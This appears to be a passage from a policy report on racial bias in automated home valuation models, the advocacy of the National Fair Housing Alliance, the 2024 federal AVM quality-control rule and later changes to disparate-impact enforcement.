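Deleting every feature that correlates with race could make valuations less accurate. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, added census data on income, education and other neighborhood characteristics, but not race, to models of property tax assessments. Accuracy improved overall, and slightly more in mostly Black neighborhoods. But the estimates fell, on average, where more than about 30 percent of residents were Black. A lower estimate reduces a homeowner's tax bill, but on a mortgage application it could reduce the amount they can borrow.

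Sparse data cause a different kind of error: a model with little information about each home tends to pull its estimates toward the local average, overvaluing cheap homes and undervaluing expensive ones. Smith and colleagues compared models using three property features with models using every feature available, in 2,059 counties. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in all but one of those. The study measured fairness between cheap and expensive homes, not between racial groups. The Urban Institute, a Washington research organization, has also pointed to missing information about a home's condition and a shortage of comparable sales, according to MReport. Without data on condition, an AVM can't distinguish a renovated house from a neglected one of the same size and age.

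Overvaluation can hurt borrowers too. In its February 2021 comment to FHFA, *Request for Information on Appraisal-Related Policies, Practices, and Processes*, the National Fair Housing Alliance recalled how inflated appraisals before the 2008 crisis left many borrowers owing more than their homes were worth. A test that checks only for low estimates would miss that harm.

The last source of bias is the test used to measure an AVM's accuracy. Suppose a home is worth $300,000, but a biased appraiser values it at $270,000. If the AVM also returns $270,000 and the lender checks it against the appraisal, the measured error is zero, even though both figures are 10 percent too low. An 80 percent loan falls from $240,000 to $216,000. A better AVM that returned $300,000 would appear 11 percent too high. The racial gap in low appraisals that Grodzicki and Cannon found makes this a realistic worry.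 Testing against sale prices avoids the appraiser's error, but a refinance has no sale price, and sale prices have the historical problem already described.

### Errors in majority-Black neighborhoods

In December 2020 the Urban Institute published an early study comparing AVM estimates with sale prices in Atlanta, Memphis and Washington. The average error in dollars was larger in majority-white neighborhoods, but the error as a percentage of the price was larger in majority-Black ones, DS News reported. *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Neal, Zhu and Young, 2021) attributes this to consistently lower prices in Black neighborhoods. For example, a $20,000 error on a $400,000 home is 5 percent, while a $15,000 error on a $150,000 home is 10 percent. The percentage matters more to a borrower because lenders limit loans to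 a share of the home's value.

Prices may not explain the whole difference. According to the NFHA's February 2021 summary, the neighborhood's predominant race still had a statistically significant effect after the researchers controlled for certain neighborhood and income characteristics. They chose not to attribute this effect to discrimination. They measured the size of the errors, regardless of direction, so the study shows that estimates are less reliable in Black neighborhoods, but not that they are systematically too low. Tech Policy Press reports that AVMs overvalue homes in communities of color as often as they undervalue them.

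Zhu, Neal and Young (2022) returned to the question in *Revisiting Automated Valuation Model Disparities in Majority-Black Neighborhoods*, using property condition data for Atlanta and Memphis. National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias* contrasts their work with a study by Veros, an AVM vendor that found no racial pattern in its own model's errors. Veros recommended using AVMs to catch biased appraisals. The Urban researchers were more cautious about this use, though they acknowledged other evidence that AVMs tend to be less biased than appraisals. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since AVMs differ in data and design, but Veros has a commercial interest in the answer.

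In June 2023, the month that regulators proposed the AVM rule, the NFHA held its Tech Equity Hackathon, a three-day contest for students, recent graduates and others. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Winning Team Announced at NFHA's Inaugural Tech Equity Hackathon* (2023) lists five tasks: test an AVM for racial bias, measure any bias, find the features behind it, describe the possible harm, and recommend policies to reduce the bias while preserving the model's performance. The winning team received $25,000. In Technical.ly's *Check out the winners of the National Fair Housing Alliance's first Tech* (2023), the NFHA's chief tech equity officer, Michael Akinwumi, said the winners were the only team to use several machine learning models to find the cause of the bias.

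The National Fair Housing Alliance says on its *Appraisal Bias* page that the hackathon demonstrated AVMs' potential to spread discrimination, and that its own audits of AVMs revealed the same dangers. Neither the page nor the announcement identifies the models or the data, or gives the size of any disparity, and the page doesn't describe the audit methods. Because outsiders cannot check these claims, the claims add little to the published studies.

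### What a model blind to race can fix

AVMs could prevent bias that arises when an appraiser sees who owns a home. The NFHA's 2021 comment includes a news story about a mixed-race couple in Jacksonville, Florida, whose home was appraised at $330,000. They removed photographs of the Black wife and her relatives, and books by Black authors, and had the white husband greet a second appraiser, who valued the home at $465,000. The story doesn't prove bias, because two appraisers can disagree for other reasons, but an AVM using the same facts about the house would have produced the same figure both times. The NFHA accepted in the comment that models reduce the variability of human decisions.

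The best evidence for this argument comes from a study of investors. Raymond (2025), in *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, studied counties in four southern states as they moved housing records into databases, making it cheaper for investors to value homes by algorithm. Before the change, minority-owned homes sold for 5.8 percent less than similar white-owned homes in the same small census area. Afterward, the gap was 3.2 percent, and it narrowed only in counties where investors using algorithms had arrived. These investors made just 2 percent of all purchases, so most of the improvement came from other buyers who had to compete with them. The investors did not earn lower returns on homes bought from minority owners, which suggests that earlier buyers had been undervaluing those homes rather than paying less because of hidden defects.

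Raymond compared neighbors, though, which misses any discount on a whole neighborhood. Figures from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) have a similar limit. According to National Mortgage News' *Automated valuation models may eliminate racial bias in appraisals*, AEI found a Black-white gap of 2.3 percent for refinances and 2.4 percent for purchases when automated valuations included race and location, but only 0.7 and 0.8 percent when it removed both. A lender can easily leave out race, but a valuation model without location would be nearly useless.

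Automation is therefore a plausible remedy for bias against a particular owner, but a much weaker one for bias against a place. It also increases the damage from any mistake. The Center for American Progress quotes a federal rulemaking notice, according to which AVMs could reduce human bias, but harm from a discriminatory one "could be widespread" because of its scale.

### Why the four statutory standards are not enough

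In 2010 Congress added section 1125 to FIRREA, the 1989 appraisal law. The section requires AVMs to meet quality control standards that ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, and require random sample testing and reviews. The six agencies responsible for the rule may also add any other factor they consider appropriate.

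In February 2022, the CFPB, one of the six, outlined a possible rule and asked whether to make nondiscrimination a fifth factor. In May, the National Fair Housing Alliance and more than 30 other civil rights, consumer and technology groups supported the idea in a letter, *CFPB Outline for the Small Business Advisory Review Panel* (2022). In a February 2021 comment, the NFHA had asked FHFA to make sure that Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's valuation models did not rely on biased data and received a careful fair lending review, but it had not proposed a fifth factor.

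The National Fair Housing Alliance and National Consumer Law Center made this argument most fully in *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2023), their August comment on the proposed rule. They argued that a lender could apply all four statutory standards and still miss discrimination, because none of them requires the lender to check how the model performs for different groups.

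If a model values 900 homes in white neighborhoods with an average error of 5 percent and 100 homes in Black neighborhoods with an average error of 15 percent, its overall average error is (900 × 5 + 100 × 15) ÷ 1,000, or 6 percent. A lender that accepts anything below 7 percent would approve the model, although its errors are three times as large in the Black neighborhoods. A random sample of 50 of these homes would include only about five from Black neighborhoods, too few to measure the error there reliably. This could happen even if the developer had clean data and no conflict of interest. The National Fair Housing Alliance and National Consumer Law Center warned that a good overall result could hide this kind of failure.

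Breaking down the errors by group would reveal this problem, and a regulator could require that under the first standard alone. But the groups also wanted lenders to look for proxies for race and to search for less discriminatory alternatives, and neither task fits naturally under the other four standards. A model could be equally accurate for every group and still rely on a proxy for race.

They also wanted nondiscrimination built into the original four standards. Accuracy checks would cover each group separately, and random samples would include enough homes from minority neighborhoods to be informative. The 2022 letter asked the agencies to define risk to include discrimination and harm to consumers as well as the lender's losses. Without these changes, a lender might treat the fifth standard as a separate compliance task, and the people testing the model might look only at overall error.

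The letter told the CFPB that the rule should add little or no cost because lenders must already control fair lending risk. If so, it is unclear why they need a new standard. The 2023 comment answers that regulators could have read nondiscrimination into their general guidance on managing models but had not done so. That is a good reason for an explicit standard, but it also means that lenders who had never tested for discrimination would face new work, which weakens the claim about cost.

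### What the NFHA asked for

The proposed rule included the fifth factor, but the NFHA and the National Consumer Law Center considered it too vague. They wanted the rule to name disparate treatment, disparate impact, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They also wanted it to state that leaving race out of a model is not enough, and that the agencies expect reviews for disparate treatment, tests for disparate impact and an analysis of less discriminatory alternatives. These checks would continue after a lender adopted the model, because markets change and better methods appear.

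Cook County offers an example of what a search for alternatives might involve. Its model tended to overvalue cheap homes relative to expensive ones, with the ratio of estimate to price falling by about 9 percent each time a home's value doubled. Acevedo Villena and colleagues kept the same data and type of model but gave more weight in training to errors on the cheapest and most expensive homes. This reduced the drop to about 4.5 percent per doubling. One measure of error rose by 3.1 percent, but the share of price variation that the model explained was essentially unchanged. They corrected for price, not race, so a lender would have to test separately whether a similar change reduced racial disparities.

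The groups also wanted the rule to cover more AVMs. The proposal excluded models used to monitor existing mortgages, to review completed valuations or to help an appraiser prepare an appraisal. If a developer sold the same AVM to a lender and an appraiser, the rule would cover only the lender's use of it. A biased AVM might also fail to flag a biased appraisal, which the lender would then accept. The groups were particularly concerned about Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems for reviewing appraisals and deciding when a loan can go ahead without one. Fannie Mae generally needs a previous appraisal of the home before it offers to skip a new one, so an old undervaluation could influence the decision.

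They asked the agencies to cover mortgage servicers, which collect payments and may use an AVM when deciding whether to modify a struggling borrower's loan. They also asked them to cover AVMs used for mortgage insurance, homeowners' insurance and shared equity contracts, in which a homeowner sells part of the home's future value. They argued that under section 1125 AVMs "shall adhere" to the standards, and that the section doesn't specify who must check them. This argument is convincing for appraisal reviews, which can change the value a lender accepts. It is less convincing for companies outside the mortgage business, because the law defines AVMs as models that mortgage originators and secondary market issuers use to determine a home's worth as collateral.

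Testing would also require data, so the groups repeated the NFHA's request for public loan-level appraisal records. In 2021 the NFHA had asked FHFA only to encourage the release of aggregate data. In a phone call on August 10, 2023, the NFHA told FHFA that testers also needed data on loans backed by other federal agencies, according to FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models Proposed Rule Meeting* (2023).

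### Principles in the rule, methods in guidance

The NFHA wanted more detail, but it did not want the rule to prescribe a particular statistical test. Methods for measuring and reducing bias were changing quickly, and a fixed test could discourage lenders from adopting a better one. The groups therefore wanted the rule to specify what lenders must check and separate guidance to explain how.

This would also help small lenders, which often license an AVM and lack the data to test it. They could ask the vendor for test results, a description of the model's inputs and a certificate that it complies with the law. The lender would still be responsible for making sure that someone had tested the model properly. The approach is weak because the agencies would have to write the guidance and keep it in force, and they can usually withdraw guidance more easily than a rule.

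The NFHA offered a starting point in an appendix of test questions. One question is whether the AVM provides a 95 percent confidence band, a range meant to show how uncertain each estimate is. Two homes might both be valued at $300,000, one with a range of $285,000 to $315,000 and the other with a range of $240,000 to $360,000. A lender could order an appraisal for the second home and check whether wide ranges were more common in Black neighborhoods.

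Another question is whether the same kinds of data are missing when the model is in use as when the developer trained it. If the training data included most renovations but current records for some neighborhoods do not, the AVM may undervalue renovated homes there. The appendix also includes a question about feedback loops. A low estimate could reduce a buyer's loan and force down the sale price, and that price could then become training data for the next version of the model.

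The 2022 appendix placed its fairness questions under the statutory standards. The 2023 version moved several of them to a new heading on nondiscrimination laws. Neither version has a section on conflicts of interest or a limit on how large a disparity can be. A lender could use the questions to check how an AVM performs for different groups, but would have to decide for itself when the results were bad enough to reject the AVM.

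## What the 2024 federal rule adopted, what it refused, and what it requires now

Six federal agencies wrote the rule on AVMs: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the National Credit Union Administration, the CFPB and FHFA. They received about 50 comments on their June 2023 proposal and changed little. They published the final version, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), on August 7, 2024, and it took effect on October 1, 2025.

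Lenders must adopt and maintain policies, practices, procedures and control systems to ensure that the AVMs they use meet five standards. Four of the standards come from section 1125 of FIRREA, and the fifth, the nondiscrimination factor, requires compliance with "applicable nondiscrimination laws." Control systems include audits, risk reviews and the information systems a lender uses to check whether its procedures work. The rule doesn't set a maximum error, prescribe a test or limit the disparity between groups.

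### Which valuations the rule covers

The rule applies to mortgage originators and to secondary market issuers, which turn mortgages into securities and include Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and private firms. The property must be the borrower's main home and have one to four units. A manufactured home qualifies even if it isn't attached to land. The rule also covers a business loan if the owner's home secures it.

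Lenders must apply the standards when they use an AVM to decide whether to make a loan, change its terms or end it. This includes decisions to freeze a home equity line of credit or refuse to modify a struggling borrower's loan. Some commenters wanted to exempt loan modifications because the added cost could fall on people already in financial distress. The agencies kept them in to protect consumers and lenders.

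The rule also covers AVMs used in "evaluations," the simpler estimates banks can use for some loans that don't need an appraisal. People who prepare evaluations don't need an appraiser's license and don't have to follow USPAP, and they rely more heavily on AVMs than appraisers do.

### How one lender would apply it

Suppose a small bank licenses an AVM from a vendor and uses it for home equity lines of credit. The bank allows total debt of up to 80 percent of a home's value, and an applicant owes $250,000 on a mortgage. If the AVM estimates the home's value at $400,000, total debt can reach $320,000, so the line can be $70,000. If the estimate is $360,000, total debt can reach only $288,000 and the line can be only $38,000, so a 10 percent lower estimate cuts the available credit by 46 percent.

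The bank needs procedures for using the AVM in this way. They might specify which homes the AVM can value, when an estimate is so uncertain that the bank should order an appraisal, and who reviews a sample of the results. The bank can choose procedures that suit its size, complexity and risk.

The bank may not have to test the AVM itself. The agencies say a lender should not rely solely on a vendor's assurances, but can use the vendor's tests if it has an appropriate way to judge whether they are sufficient. A bank employee might compare the vendor's results with an outside tester's and ask the vendor for the AVM's errors in majority-Black and majority-white neighborhoods. The rule doesn't let the bank force the vendor to answer. If the vendor refuses, the bank might have to find another vendor or order appraisals, because it remains responsible for complying with the law.

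If the vendor reports an average error of 5 percent in white neighborhoods and 12 percent in Black ones, the bank must decide whether that is acceptable, because the rule sets no threshold.

A year later, the bank runs the AVM on all its existing loans to check their risk. The rule doesn't cover that check. But if the bank then uses a lower estimate to cut the homeowner's credit line, the rule applies again.

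### The rule against NFHA's requests

The table compares the rule with what the National Fair Housing Alliance and National Consumer Law Center supported or asked for in August 2023.

| Request | Final rule |
|---|---|
| A separate nondiscrimination factor | Adopted |
| General principles instead of a fixed test | Adopted |
| Explicit testing for disparate impact | Not adopted |
| A search for less discriminatory alternatives | Not adopted |
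| Coverage of AVMs that appraisers use | Refused |
| Coverage of AVMs that review appraisals | Refused |
| Coverage of portfolio monitoring | Refused |
| Duties on AVM developers | Refused; lenders and issuers remain responsible |
| Coverage of appraisal waivers at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Adopted |
| Coverage of the two companies' appraisal review systems | Refused where a system only reviews a completed valuation |
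| Coverage of mortgage servicers | Partial; the rule leaves out companies that only service loans, unless they act for a lender or issuer |
| Coverage of mortgage insurance and shared equity contracts | Only where the decision is also a covered credit decision |
| Coverage of installment sales contracts | Adopted |
| New guidance on testing | Refused "at this time" |
| Public loan-level appraisal data | No commitment |

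Every adopted item in the table was already in the agencies' June 2023 proposal. The agencies made none of the major changes the two groups wanted.

The agencies had a reasonable case for leaving AVMs used by appraisers out of the rule. Under USPAP, an appraiser must be able to support a valuation without relying on an AVM, and lenders would struggle to control the software that many independent appraisers use. Some commenters added that appraisers rarely have access to lenders' AVMs. But the NFHA had pointed out that the public has little information about how appraisers use these models.

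The exclusion for appraisal reviews is harder to defend. The agencies reason that the appraisal determines the home's value and the review is a separate check. But they acknowledge in a footnote that reviews generally happen before the lender gives final approval to the loan, so an AVM used in a review can still affect the value the lender accepts.

Appraisal waivers show how fine this distinction is. A lender sends Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac the contract price, or its own estimate for a refinance, and that company's model checks whether the figure is acceptable. The rule covers that check, but not a similar check of an appraiser's figure. The agencies can argue that the model matters more in a waiver because no appraiser values the home, but that argument doesn't address cases where an appraisal and the AVM checking it share the same bias.

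For waivers, the rule makes Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac responsible for their own models, which lenders cannot inspect. The NFHA had wanted lenders to share the responsibility, for example by obtaining a certificate that the model complied with the law.

Installment sales contracts, in which a buyer pays the seller over time instead of taking out an ordinary mortgage, are also important to the NFHA. It told the agencies that Black buyers use these contracts disproportionately, and that AVMs are more common in them because the homes tend to be cheaper. The agencies agreed that these buyers are often vulnerable and kept the contracts in the rule.

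### NFHA's words in the preamble

The agencies summarize comments in the preamble without naming who sent them, but some passages clearly come from the NFHA's letter. The NFHA warned that a narrow definition of "mortgage" would harm protected groups by "excluding broad swaths of the market from the quality control standards," and the agencies attribute the same words to "another commenter." They also repeat the NFHA's statement that "discrimination should be understood as a safety and soundness risk" and its description of guidance as "the appropriate venue" for more detailed questions.

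The matching text shows that agency staff read the letter closely enough to reproduce its arguments, but not that the letter changed the rule. The agencies repeated the NFHA's argument for naming disparate impact in the rule's text but did not name it there. On installment contracts, they accepted an argument like the NFHA's, but it supported a definition they had already proposed.

The CFPB had also raised the idea of a nondiscrimination factor before the National Fair Housing Alliance (2022) and its allies wrote in support of it. On June 2, 2023, more than two months before its letter on the proposal, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2023) welcomed the agencies' plan to include a nondiscrimination standard and credited an earlier CFPB proposal. Other advocates made similar arguments, including the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Center for Responsible Lending, which warned that AVMs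 could replicate appraisal bias on a mass scale. The NFHA's 2022 letter may have encouraged the agencies to keep the idea, but its effect can't be separated from everyone else's using these documents.

### Lenders' objections

Most commenters supported the flexible approach, and many supported the nondiscrimination factor. Several opposed it.

Some on the banks' side argued that the factor duplicates existing law, because lenders already have to obey the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and examiners already check their compliance. The agencies agreed that the laws apply, but wanted an independent requirement for lenders to have procedures that deal specifically with discrimination by AVMs. This requirement adds to existing law because a lender with no such procedures could violate the rule before anyone shows that its AVM has harmed a borrower.

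Small lenders said they couldn't do the testing. A community bank or credit union may have too few loans for a meaningful statistical test and no one qualified to run it. Commenters suggested exempting loans of $400,000 or less that a lender keeps, letting lenders rely on outside certification, or giving small lenders a safe harbor from liability. The SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that speaks for small businesses, also submitted concerns (*Advocacy Submits Comments on the Joint Agencies' NPRM on Automated Valuation Models*, 2023).

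The agencies replied that section 1125 contains no exemptions or safe harbors and that small lenders could adopt simpler procedures. The OCC estimated that compliance would take a small bank 180 hours and cost $23,040 a year. It expected a significant economic effect on 24 of the roughly 590 small institutions affected. The Federal Reserve put the initial cost at about $18,700 per small bank and thought most small lenders under its supervision either didn't use AVMs for these decisions or already had most of the necessary controls.

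The rule's flexibility may keep costs down, but a small bank still has too few loans to test an AVM itself, so it has to depend on the vendor or on someone who can combine data from many lenders. Several commenters proposed an independent nonprofit to test AVMs for accuracy and racial bias. The agencies said such a body could help, but they did not create one.

Lenders also objected that vendors keep their models secret and that a small customer has little power to demand information, so they wanted vendors to carry the burden. The agencies answered that section 1125 applies to originators and issuers, and that lenders should be able to work with vendors as they do on other rules. Another commenter supported this, reporting that vendors already answer lenders' compliance questionnaires once or twice a year. Those answers would help only if they included results by neighborhood or race.

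One commenter feared private lawsuits because the CFPB put its version of the rule in Regulation Z. That regulation mainly implements the Truth in Lending Act, which lets borrowers sue for statutory damages. The CFPB replied that its authority for the AVM rule comes from FIRREA, not the Truth in Lending Act. That makes such a suit harder to bring, but a court could still have to decide whether borrowers can sue.

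Others predicted that lenders would give up AVMs and return to appraisals, raising costs for borrowers, especially in rural areas. Two commenters said documented cases of AVM bias were uncommon, and one added that the rule could reduce the use of a technology that can remove appraisers' personal bias. The agencies replied that a biased model could do widespread harm, and they expected the rule's flexibility to limit the cost. The research on Black neighborhoods supports their concern about accuracy, but it doesn't show whether this rule would make valuations fairer or simply make AVMs less attractive.

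Critics and supporters both wanted clearer instructions. In CUCollaborate's *Groups Clash Over Discrimination Standard in Automated Valuation Rule*, a commenter named Akin asks for a list of warning signs, which would let developers know that credit unions could check their models. The NFHA wanted guidance on disparate impact tests and less discriminatory alternatives. The agencies referred both sides to existing guidance, some of it from 1994 and 2009, and declined to write existing guidance into the rule because that would make it harder to update.

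### What "applicable nondiscrimination laws" means

The nondiscrimination factor requires procedures for complying with other laws and doesn't itself define discrimination, so its force depends on what those laws prohibit and who enforces them.

If the law prohibits only disparate treatment, a bank using the AVM with a 5 percent error in white neighborhoods and 12 percent in Black ones mainly needs to ensure that the model does not use race or a proxy for it. If the law also prohibits disparate impact, the bank should ask whether the difference is justified and look for a less discriminatory alternative. The NFHA wanted the rule to require those steps explicitly. Because the rule doesn't, a change in how agencies interpret civil rights law can weaken the nondiscrimination factor even if the rule stays the same.

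That has begun to happen. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a final rule amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to provide that the Act does not allow disparate impact claims. The CFPB had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The change took effect on July 21. By then the CFPB had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in fair lending supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports.

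In July 2025 the OCC, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop examining for disparate impact. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the CFPB's rule as one of several administration actions to curb fair lending supervision and enforcement. An OCC examiner can still ask a bank for its AVM procedures, but is now unlikely to ask whether they include a disparate impact test.

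HUD's change is at an earlier stage. In 2013 it adopted a regulation that formally interpreted the Fair Housing Act to allow disparate impact claims and set out what each side must prove. In January 2026 it proposed in the Federal Register (2026) to rescind its disparate impact regulations. HUD argued that courts, not a federal agency, should interpret the Act on this point, according to NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*. The proposal follows Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026).

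The rescission was still a proposal on April 27, when Lehman (2026) explained in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that it would leave courts to decide these claims without HUD's test. In September the NFHA still described the administration as moving to eliminate a 50-year-old civil rights standard, apparently disparate impact.

### What still binds lenders

Neither agency can repeal a statute or overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects even if HUD withdraws its regulations. For mortgage lenders, continued liability under the Fair Housing Act matters more than the change to Regulation B. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending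 Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the CFPB's rule will matter most for credit cards, car loans and other lending outside the Fair Housing Act. It describes the risk of disparate impact claims as "very much alive" for many home lenders.

The CFPB's rule also does not change state laws that recognize disparate impact, and Consumer Finance Monitor names New Jersey as the most notable example. The AVM rule doesn't limit "applicable" laws to federal ones, although the agencies discuss only federal statutes when explaining the nondiscrimination factor.

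On the best reading of the rule, then, a lender's AVM procedures should still address disparate impact, because the Fair Housing Act is plainly an applicable law. But the federal agencies best placed to check those procedures have become less likely to look for disparate impact. A borrower could sue under the Act, but would need evidence about a model that even the lender may not be able to inspect.

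State attorneys general could fill some of the gap. The agencies list them among the enforcers of the AVM rule, and section 1125 gives them, the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission authority over appraisal market participants that the bank regulators don't supervise, probably including many nonbank mortgage companies. On September 17, 2026, fourteen attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including those in housing and lending. The National Fair Housing Alliance praised them in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026). A lender that operates in several states may therefore need to test its AVM for disparate impact even if its federal examiner never asks for the results.
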